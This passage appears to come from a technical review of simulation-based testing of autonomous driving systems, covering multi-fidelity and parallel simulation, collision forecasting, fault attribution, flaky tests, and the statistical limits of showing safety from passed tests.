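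To test whether the classifier was responsible for SimFusion's gains, the team replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version on Autoware and 22% more on FrenetiX, and the team concludes that the gains come from the learned choice. But these figures imply that random choice found roughly 180 failures per search on Autoware, compared with about 100 for the expensive-only search and about 210 for SimFusion. On FrenetiX, random choice found about 36, compared with about 16 for the expensive-only search and about 44 for SimFusion. Random choice therefore achieved around 70% of SimFusion's gain over the expensive-only search.

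It isn't obvious why mixing simulators at random works so well. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator scores scenarios differently, so a scenario that looks unpromising in one may look promising in the other. This could keep the search from settling on one kind of scenario too early. If that is right, a team with two simulators could get most of the benefit by alternating between them, with no training data. It would be worth testing this on other pairs of simulators.

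To measure how varied the failures were, the team clustered all of them by features such as speed and closest distance. SimFusion's failures covered 88 to 100% of the clusters, compared with 60 to 83% for the expensive-only search. In the braking test, though, its failures were spread much less evenly over the clusters than those from either the expensive-only search or the surrogate.

### The cost of training and the failures it misses

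SimFusion needs paired runs before it can start, and these took 7.4 hours for Autoware. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate when its training is included.

SimFusion is less useful for a single search. In the braking test, a three-hour search finds 247 failures. Including the 7.4 hours of preparation, that is 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the expensive-only search, which needs no preparation. A second search would lower SimFusion's average to 98 seconds. The training has to be repeated for a different type of scenario, and perhaps after a major change to the ADS.

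The team also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and ran them in the slower one. In the braking test 20% of them failed, and in the lane-change test 16% did. SimFusion found 1,481 failures in its six braking searches and 263 in its lane-change searches. If the samples are representative, it missed up to about 200 more in the braking searches and about 60 more in the lane-change searches.

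These rates are higher than the threshold suggests. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, fewer than one in five of the scenarios above 0.8 would disagree, and usually far fewer, since many score well above 0.8. The classifier is probably overconfident during a search, when evolution produces more dangerous scenarios than those in its training data. A small audit also suggests this, since the classifier's recall in the braking test fell from 0.97 on the training data to 0.72 during the search.

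None of this is a problem if the aim is to find failures to fix, but a tester can't treat a pass in the less compute-intensive simulator alone as evidence of safety.

A related tool, MFBO-Drive, picks a scenario and a level of fidelity together at each step, rather than choosing the scenario first and the simulator afterwards. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues present this as a single optimisation problem in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a paper for a conference in June 2026. Sorokin and colleagues describe the method as adjusting settings such as the simulator's frame rate, which would avoid the work of making two simulators reproduce the same scene.

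### Running scenarios side by side

Running simulations in parallel is a simpler way to get more tests. In Drivora, the testing platform by Cheng and colleagues, the search engine produces a population of *N* scenarios and a scheduler distributes them over *K* copies of CARLA, each in its own container.

Each generation has to finish before the next begins, which limits the speed-up from adding simulators. With 20 scenarios of 30 seconds each, one simulator needs 10 minutes per generation, eight need 90 seconds (three rounds), and twenty need 30 seconds. A twenty-first would sit idle unless the population grew. One slow scenario also delays the start of the next generation.

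Still, eight simulators complete nearly seven times as many tests per hour as one, while SimFusion completed 11% more than the search that used only expensive simulations. For a team with spare graphics cards, parallel runs are the obvious first step. They save time but don't reduce the total computation, so it is useful to combine them with SimFusion. Sorokin and colleagues plan to run several simulators of each kind at once.

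Drivora also reduces the human time needed for comparisons, since it connects 12 ADSs and five testing methods to one scenario format. It can place several cars driven by the same ADS in one scene, and in one such test three of them blocked each other permanently. Cheng and colleagues have so far published only demonstrations, not a systematic comparison of the five methods.

### Testing only around a forecast collision

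A simulation can also spend most of its time on irrelevant driving. A near miss may last a few seconds in a drive of several minutes, but a fuzzer that mutates the starting state has to simulate the whole drive each time. Foresee, which Naziri and colleagues ran after DriveFuzz, saves time by rerunning only the dangerous part.

Foresee's forecaster works on the log of a run that ended safely, so it needs no extra simulation. It lists the vehicles that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and the pedestrians that came within 50 m, and checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's. For those whose paths didn't cross, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn several times and checks whether any resulting path would have passed within 2 m of them. These changes account for an ADS that drives a little differently each time. Foresee then ranks the moments by risk, cuts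 a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top few, and runs four mutated versions of each clip.

The ranking made a large difference for InterFuser, one of the two end-to-end systems in the main experiment. With up to four ten-second clips per route, Foresee caused 94 collisions from 274 clips, while a version that took close encounters in the order they happened caused 30 from 335.

For comparison, the team also fuzzed a clip around every second of the InterFuser runs. This found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, or 3.5 an hour. Foresee took 6.4 hours and found 14.6 an hour, so it found fewer than half as many collisions but about four times as fast. A ten-second clip took 30 seconds on average because cars waited at traffic lights or got stuck, so the time saved is less than the clip length suggests.

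The forecast helped much less with TransFuser, the other system. Clips around random points on the route led to 21 collisions, and Foresee's clips led to 28. The team calculated the effect size as 0.11 standard deviations. They report 129% more failures than with random choice, but that figure pools the two systems and comes almost entirely from InterFuser.

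## Which reported violations are real faults

The comparisons so far have mostly counted violations, but a developer has to decide which ones call for a repair. Some are crashes that no driver could have prevented. Others disappear when the tester reruns the scenario, and still others come from the simulator, like the three CARLA bugs among DriveFuzz's results. Whether one scenario exposes a real fault is also weaker evidence about similar scenarios than most search methods assume.

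### Crashes that no driver could prevent

A fuzzer that rewards close encounters will, if nothing holds it back, send an NPC into the ego vehicle's path with no time to react. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the result a false rejection: the ADS fails a test that its vehicle could not have passed. They gathered figures from several papers whose researchers had worked out who caused each crash:

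| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| NPCs steered by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |
| Random starting states in the CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

The first row is odd because AV-Fuzzer's own oracle was supposed to count only crashes that the ego vehicle caused. Either the later run used a looser oracle or the reviewers judged fault differently.

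Fault is also different from avoidability. If a car runs a stop sign and hits the ego vehicle, the other driver is to blame, but the ego vehicle may have had three seconds to brake. Avoidability depends on physics, so a tester can often calculate it from the log.

For a cut-in, the formula from the worked example at the start gives the answer. With a reaction time of *r* seconds and a braking rate of *b* in place of the fixed values, an ego vehicle that is Δ*v* faster than the NPC can avoid a collision by braking if it has a gap of at least

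*g* = Δ*v* × *r* + Δ*v*² / (2*b*)

at the moment the NPC enters its lane. The table applies this to an ego vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). One driver reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. The other is the toy driver from the worked example (one second and 4 m/s²).

| NPC speed | Smallest gap, emergency driver | Smallest gap, toy driver |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |
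| 14 m/s | 5.3 m | 10.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 22.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 21.6 m | 43.1 m |
| 0 m/s | 35.0 m | 70.0 m |

Below the first figure, braking can't prevent the crash, although swerving might if a lane is free. Between the two figures, a better driver would have avoided the crash. Scenario E in the worked example had an NPC at 14 m/s and a gap of 9 m, so its crash was a real fault. With a gap of 5 m, it would have been a false rejection.

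Whether a reported violation is a real fault depends on the braking limit the tester puts into the formula. Li, Sifakis and colleagues use the vehicle's own limits, which the developers either state or measure in tests. If the limits are measured, an ADS that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² would be excused for every crash that harder braking would have prevented, so the limit should come from the tyres and the road.

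### Tests that are too easy

The opposite error is a false acceptance, in which the ADS passes a test that required nothing of it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues give the example of a merge in which the ego vehicle comes from a side road and has to give way, another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and a third is stopped beyond the merging point.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m before the merging point at 5 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the limit on the main road is 15 m/s. It can always wait, because it needs only 2.5 m to stop. If it goes first, it reaches the merging point after 2.6 seconds at 10.2 m/s, and then needs 10.5 m to stop behind the stationary car. Ignoring the length of the cars, the possibilities are:

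| Distance of the approaching car from the merging point | Safe choices for the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| under 39 m | wait |
| 39 to 60 m | wait, or accelerate and go first |
| over 60 m | wait, or go first without changing speed |

A pass in the last row proves little, because a car that ignored all traffic would also pass. The demanding tests are around 39 m, where the ADS has to judge correctly whether it can proceed safely.

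To avoid both errors, Li, Sifakis and colleagues recommend short scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to give way and every NPC obeys the law on a fixed path. The NPCs then can't be at fault, and the tester can calculate the hardest case in which a crash is still avoidable. This is a sound way to determine fault, but it leaves out reckless drivers, whom an ADS will also meet. A fuzzer can include them if the tester records who broke a rule in each crash and whether the ego vehicle had room to brake.

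### Letting the tested system drive every car

*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DoppelTest, which puts several copies of Apollo 7.0 on the same road and lets them drive every car. Cars that follow the rules and watch one another should not collide, so a collision means that at least one copy has made a mistake.

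Apollo has no built-in way to run several copies of itself on the same road. DoppelTest therefore reads each copy's position, heading and speed, and passes them to the other copies as if their sensors had detected the car. It needs no separate simulator, and a scenario takes about 47 seconds in total.

A scenario contains two to five cars, pedestrians and a timetable for the traffic lights. Mutation and crossover change one of these three parts at a time, and can add or remove a road user. NSGA-II ranks the scenarios on four goals: the closest approach between road users, the number of different decisions the cars make (such as stopping or giving way), the number of pairs whose routes overlap, and the number of violations. The oracles check for collisions, red-light violations, stop-sign violations and cases in which Apollo finds no route although one exists.

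In 240 hours on the Borregas Avenue map, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai, Chen and colleagues checked all of them by hand and rejected 42, in which a pedestrian walked into a slow car that had the right of way. DoppelTest's pedestrians follow fixed paths and pay no attention to traffic, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them. The other 123 fell into eight categories:

| What Apollo did wrong | Scenarios |
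|---|---|
| Didn't react when another car changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled through a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s | 33 |
| Didn't replan for a car moving slowly into its path | 19 |
| Predicted another car's path wrongly | 12 |
| Used the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle and hit a car on the way back | 9 |
| Stopped on the stop line, then drove on at red | 5 |
| Overtook at a junction instead of giving way | 2 |
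| Found no route although one existed | 2 |

The red-light fault occurs because Apollo looks for traffic lights only along a line that starts at the front of the car. If the car brakes late for a yellow light and stops with its front over the stop line, the light is no longer on the line Apollo searches, and the car sets off again. Huai, Chen and colleagues asked a police officer, who confirmed that a driver would get a ticket for this. LawBreaker had earlier found Apollo 6.0 hesitating at a yellow light and then crossing on red, which may be the same fault.

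For comparison, a random generator ran for the same 240 hours, with a single Apollo car among cars that kept a constant speed and did not react to anything around them. It produced 1,109 collisions, and the other car was at fault in all of them. In 1,097, the other car ran into the back of the Apollo car. A raw collision count can therefore reveal little about Apollo's faults, but it would be unfair to judge most fuzzers by this result. By the figures above, about two thirds of DriveFuzz's crashes were the ego vehicle's fault.

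DoppelTest's own total is also too high. Li, Sifakis and colleagues report only four distinct crashes among the 52 in another set of 330 DoppelTest scenarios. The rest repeated those four with extra cars that did not affect the outcome.

### Interacting vehicles in 2026

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, a tool that builds on DoppelTest but searches for varied interactions instead of violations. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably caused the change. It sorts interactions by whether the plan moved ahead, back, left, right or diagonally. The search favours scenarios that have many interactions, include kinds that have come up less often, and use as few cars as possible, because fewer cars make a failure easier to understand.

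On Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types. On FrenetiX, EVITA found significantly more collision types on all five road networks over ten repeats.

A collision type here is a combination of the part of the car that was hit, the impact speed and the impact angle. Cavaleri and colleagues report that all the collisions came from failed overtaking and had a relative angle of around 20 degrees, so the 14 types could be variants of a few overtaking mistakes. The reason for the gain is also uncertain. Cavaleri and colleagues argue that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions, but on Apollo the two tools triggered similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied.

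In the Apollo tests, at least, neither tool can find perception faults, because the cars receive one another's exact positions. They also cannot produce a driver who behaves differently from the tested system. If Apollo never tailgates at 140 km/h, the tests will never include a car that does. Because the copies behave alike, two of them may interact smoothly where a human driver would be taken by surprise. Two overcautious copies may also wait for each other forever without breaking any of DoppelTest's rules, because it has no oracle for stranded cars. Cheng and colleagues saw three copies of one ADS block each other in this way.

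### The same scenario, a different result

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and the researchers discarded them.

Amini and colleagues found that flaky tests were quite common in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), and trained classifiers to recognise them from a few runs, according to Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco's *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). One suspected cause is the timing of messages between the simulator and the ADS. In a more recent study, Osikowicz and colleagues judged a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky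 and blamed simulator bugs and the rendering engine, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

The traffic may also differ without the tester noticing. By default, CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested cars and pedestrians it placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) identifies concurrency as another cause of differing results in software that runs many processes at once, since the processes don't always finish in the same order.

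This noise adds a few doubtful entries to the list and also affects the search, because the fuzzer ranks scenarios by their noisy scores. Suppose the minimum distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 m. If scenario A averages 2 m and scenario B averages 3 m, a single run of each puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each reduces this to 8% but takes four times as many runs.

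Selection also favours lucky scores. If 20 scenarios are equally dangerous, the one that looks best after one run each will seem about 1.9 m closer to a crash than it really is. Many fuzzers keep the best scenarios without rerunning them, so a lucky scenario keeps its score and continues to win tournaments, even though its children score no better on average than those of other scenarios. A simple remedy is to rerun each survivor once per generation and use its average score.

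Reruns can also discard real faults. If a tester keeps only scenarios that fail in all five reruns, one that fails 90% of the time has just a 59% chance of being kept. Little is lost if the randomness comes from the simulator. But Huai, Chen and colleagues note that Apollo's own modules give different outputs when a scenario is rerun. That randomness would also occur on the road. Reporting how often a scenario fails is more useful than simply keeping or discarding it.

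### MultiSim, searching in two simulators at once

Rerunning a scenario in the same simulator can't expose an error that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe a 70 m road with three bends where the same lane-keeping software stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in the BeamNG and Donkey simulators.

MultiSim runs every scenario in two simulators and uses NSGA-II to search for roads with four objectives. Two are to maximise the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator. The other two are to keep the difference between these distances small and to make each new road unlike earlier ones. A road counts as a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both simulators. SimFusion uses one simulator for most scenarios and relies on the result from the more realistic one to decide whether a failure counts.

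In the paper's first version, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested Dave-2, the camera-based steering network from the 2023 tool competition. Each search used a population of 20 roads and ran for six hours, and they repeated it ten times. They then sampled the failures and ran each sampled failure five times in any simulator the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time.

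| Search | Share of sampled failures that were valid |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Separate searches in two simulators, each checked in the other | 65% |
| MultiSim, average of three pairs | 70% |
| MultiSim, BeamNG with Donkey | 99% |
| MultiSim, BeamNG with Udacity | 55% |

The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers checked those failures in Udacity, where the car steers less sharply than in BeamNG or Donkey. A road that makes the car fail in those two will easily make it fail in Udacity as well. The comparison also slightly favours MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in two others, five times in each.

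MultiSim found no more valid failures than the best single-simulator search, but it reported fewer invalid ones, so developers waste less time on failures caused by the simulator. It was slower to start. The best pair of simulators needed 40% of the budget to find its first valid failure, compared with 22 to 26% for single simulators. In the revised version, which covers three lane-keeping systems, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco report a 66% higher rate of valid failures than with one simulator, and up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as with separate searches.

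They also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. It was right 83% of the time. The predicted disagreements lay mostly between the roads the car handled and those it didn't. This makes sense, because a small difference in physics decides the result near the limit of what the car can handle. It is also a problem for fuzzers, since a fitness score steers the search to that boundary.

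Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a violation is a real fault, because the simulators may share a simplification. A failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces could also be real.

### Failing the easier test

If an ADS safely merges in front of a car that is 40 m away, most people would assume that it can also do so when the car is 50 m away. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call an ADS rational if passing a test always implies passing every easier one. One test is easier than another if every safe way to handle the harder one is also safe in the easier one.

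The tests covered eight ADSs merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs and with traffic lights. In each situation, the tests varied the distances of the approaching car and of the stationary car ahead. For each ADS, the table gives the share of test cases that failed in the situation where that share was highest.

| ADS | Failed at the switch from waiting to going | Failed an easier case after passing a harder one |
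|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Autoware | 61.2% | none |
| CARLA's autopilot | 47.5% | none |
| LGSVL's autopilot | 58.1% | none |
| InterFuser | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| MILE | 60.3% | 7.3% |
| TransFuser | 71.5% | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The first column contains the failures that a fuzzer should find. In these, the ADS overestimates its chance of getting across before the other car arrives, and the crash happens close to the limit of what is possible. LMDrive's figure is low partly because it failed at the junctions whatever the traffic, and the researchers counted those failures separately. The second column contains the surprising failures, which occur in all four end-to-end systems but only one of the four modular systems.

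A change that shouldn't matter can also alter a driving system's decision. In one merge, LMDrive went ahead of a car 35 m away. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both.

Such failures violate the assumption behind the search that scenarios become gradually more dangerous as they approach a crash. AutoFuzz's hidden pedestrian, who was in danger only at a middle speed, is another example. If an ADS merges safely when the approaching car is 60 m or 45 m away but crashes at 52 m, a search that minimises distance moves on towards 40 m and misses the failure.

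The problem is real but modest. Easier cases failed in at most 7% of the tests, so for most scenarios the slope still guides a search in the right direction, and most of the failures in the table lie where a search for dangerous scenarios would look. Some of the isolated failures could also be noise. Li, Sifakis and colleagues don't report running individual cases more than once, and random failures in a few per cent of runs would produce a similar pattern. Repeating each isolated failure ten times would show whether it was noise.

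### Starting from the middle

A second property, determinacy, concerns tests that start partway through a manoeuvre. If a car stops safely from 30 m/s, it should also stop safely in a new test that starts at 27.5 m/s, with the obstacle as far away as it was when the car slowed to that speed in the first test.

At a constant braking rate, a car that has slowed to a given speed needs the same distance to stop as a car that starts at that speed. At 6 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 75 m. Slowing to 27.5 m/s uses 12 m of this and leaves 63 m, which is what a car starting at 27.5 m/s needs. But Apollo needed 26.0 m more when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 m more. Seven of the eight ADSs failed this test for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration.

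CARLA's autopilot passed one test but crashed when restarted partway through it. In the original test, it started 11.05 m from a junction at 5 m/s, with another car 27.6 m away, and got across. After 2.7 m, it had reached 6.3 m/s. When the researchers started a new test from that state, with the other car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other car.

A test that starts with the car already at speed may behave differently from a full drive, plausibly because control software often bases its next command on previous ones, and such a test has none. Unlike flakiness, this difference would appear on every run. It matters for Foresee, which rebuilds a few seconds around a near miss and starts the car from there. A crash in such a clip may not occur in the full drive, and a clip without a crash doesn't show that the original moment was safe. A tester can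 check a crash by running the whole route with the same change, if the other cars can still reach the same place.

### What an empty list of failures proves

Each test an ADS passes is evidence only about the scenario that ran, unless the ADS is rational or determinate. A fuzzer can therefore search hard and find no violations without showing that the ADS is safe. If the ADS were rational, a tester could run the hardest cases that are still passable, and a pass would cover everything easier. If it were also determinate, fewer tests would be needed, because passing one long manoeuvre would cover every shorter one that starts along the way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues recommend designing ADSs to have both properties, but find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system.

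Random testing can't easily show that a driving system is reliable enough. If *n* randomly drawn scenarios all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 1,000 passes show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such scenarios fail. Li, Sifakis and colleagues put the required failure rate for driving at around 10<sup>−8</sup> an hour. By the same rule, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single simulator running in real time.

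Even the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to a fuzzer's runs, because the fuzzer chooses its scenarios instead of sampling them at random from traffic. Importance sampling can correct for deliberately dangerous tests by weighting each result by the probability of its scenario in real traffic, divided by the probability that the tester would draw it. With a genetic algorithm, that second probability is unknown because each scenario depends on all the earlier ones. A team that wants a failure rate as well as a list of failures has to set aside part of its test budget for scenarios drawn from a known distribution.
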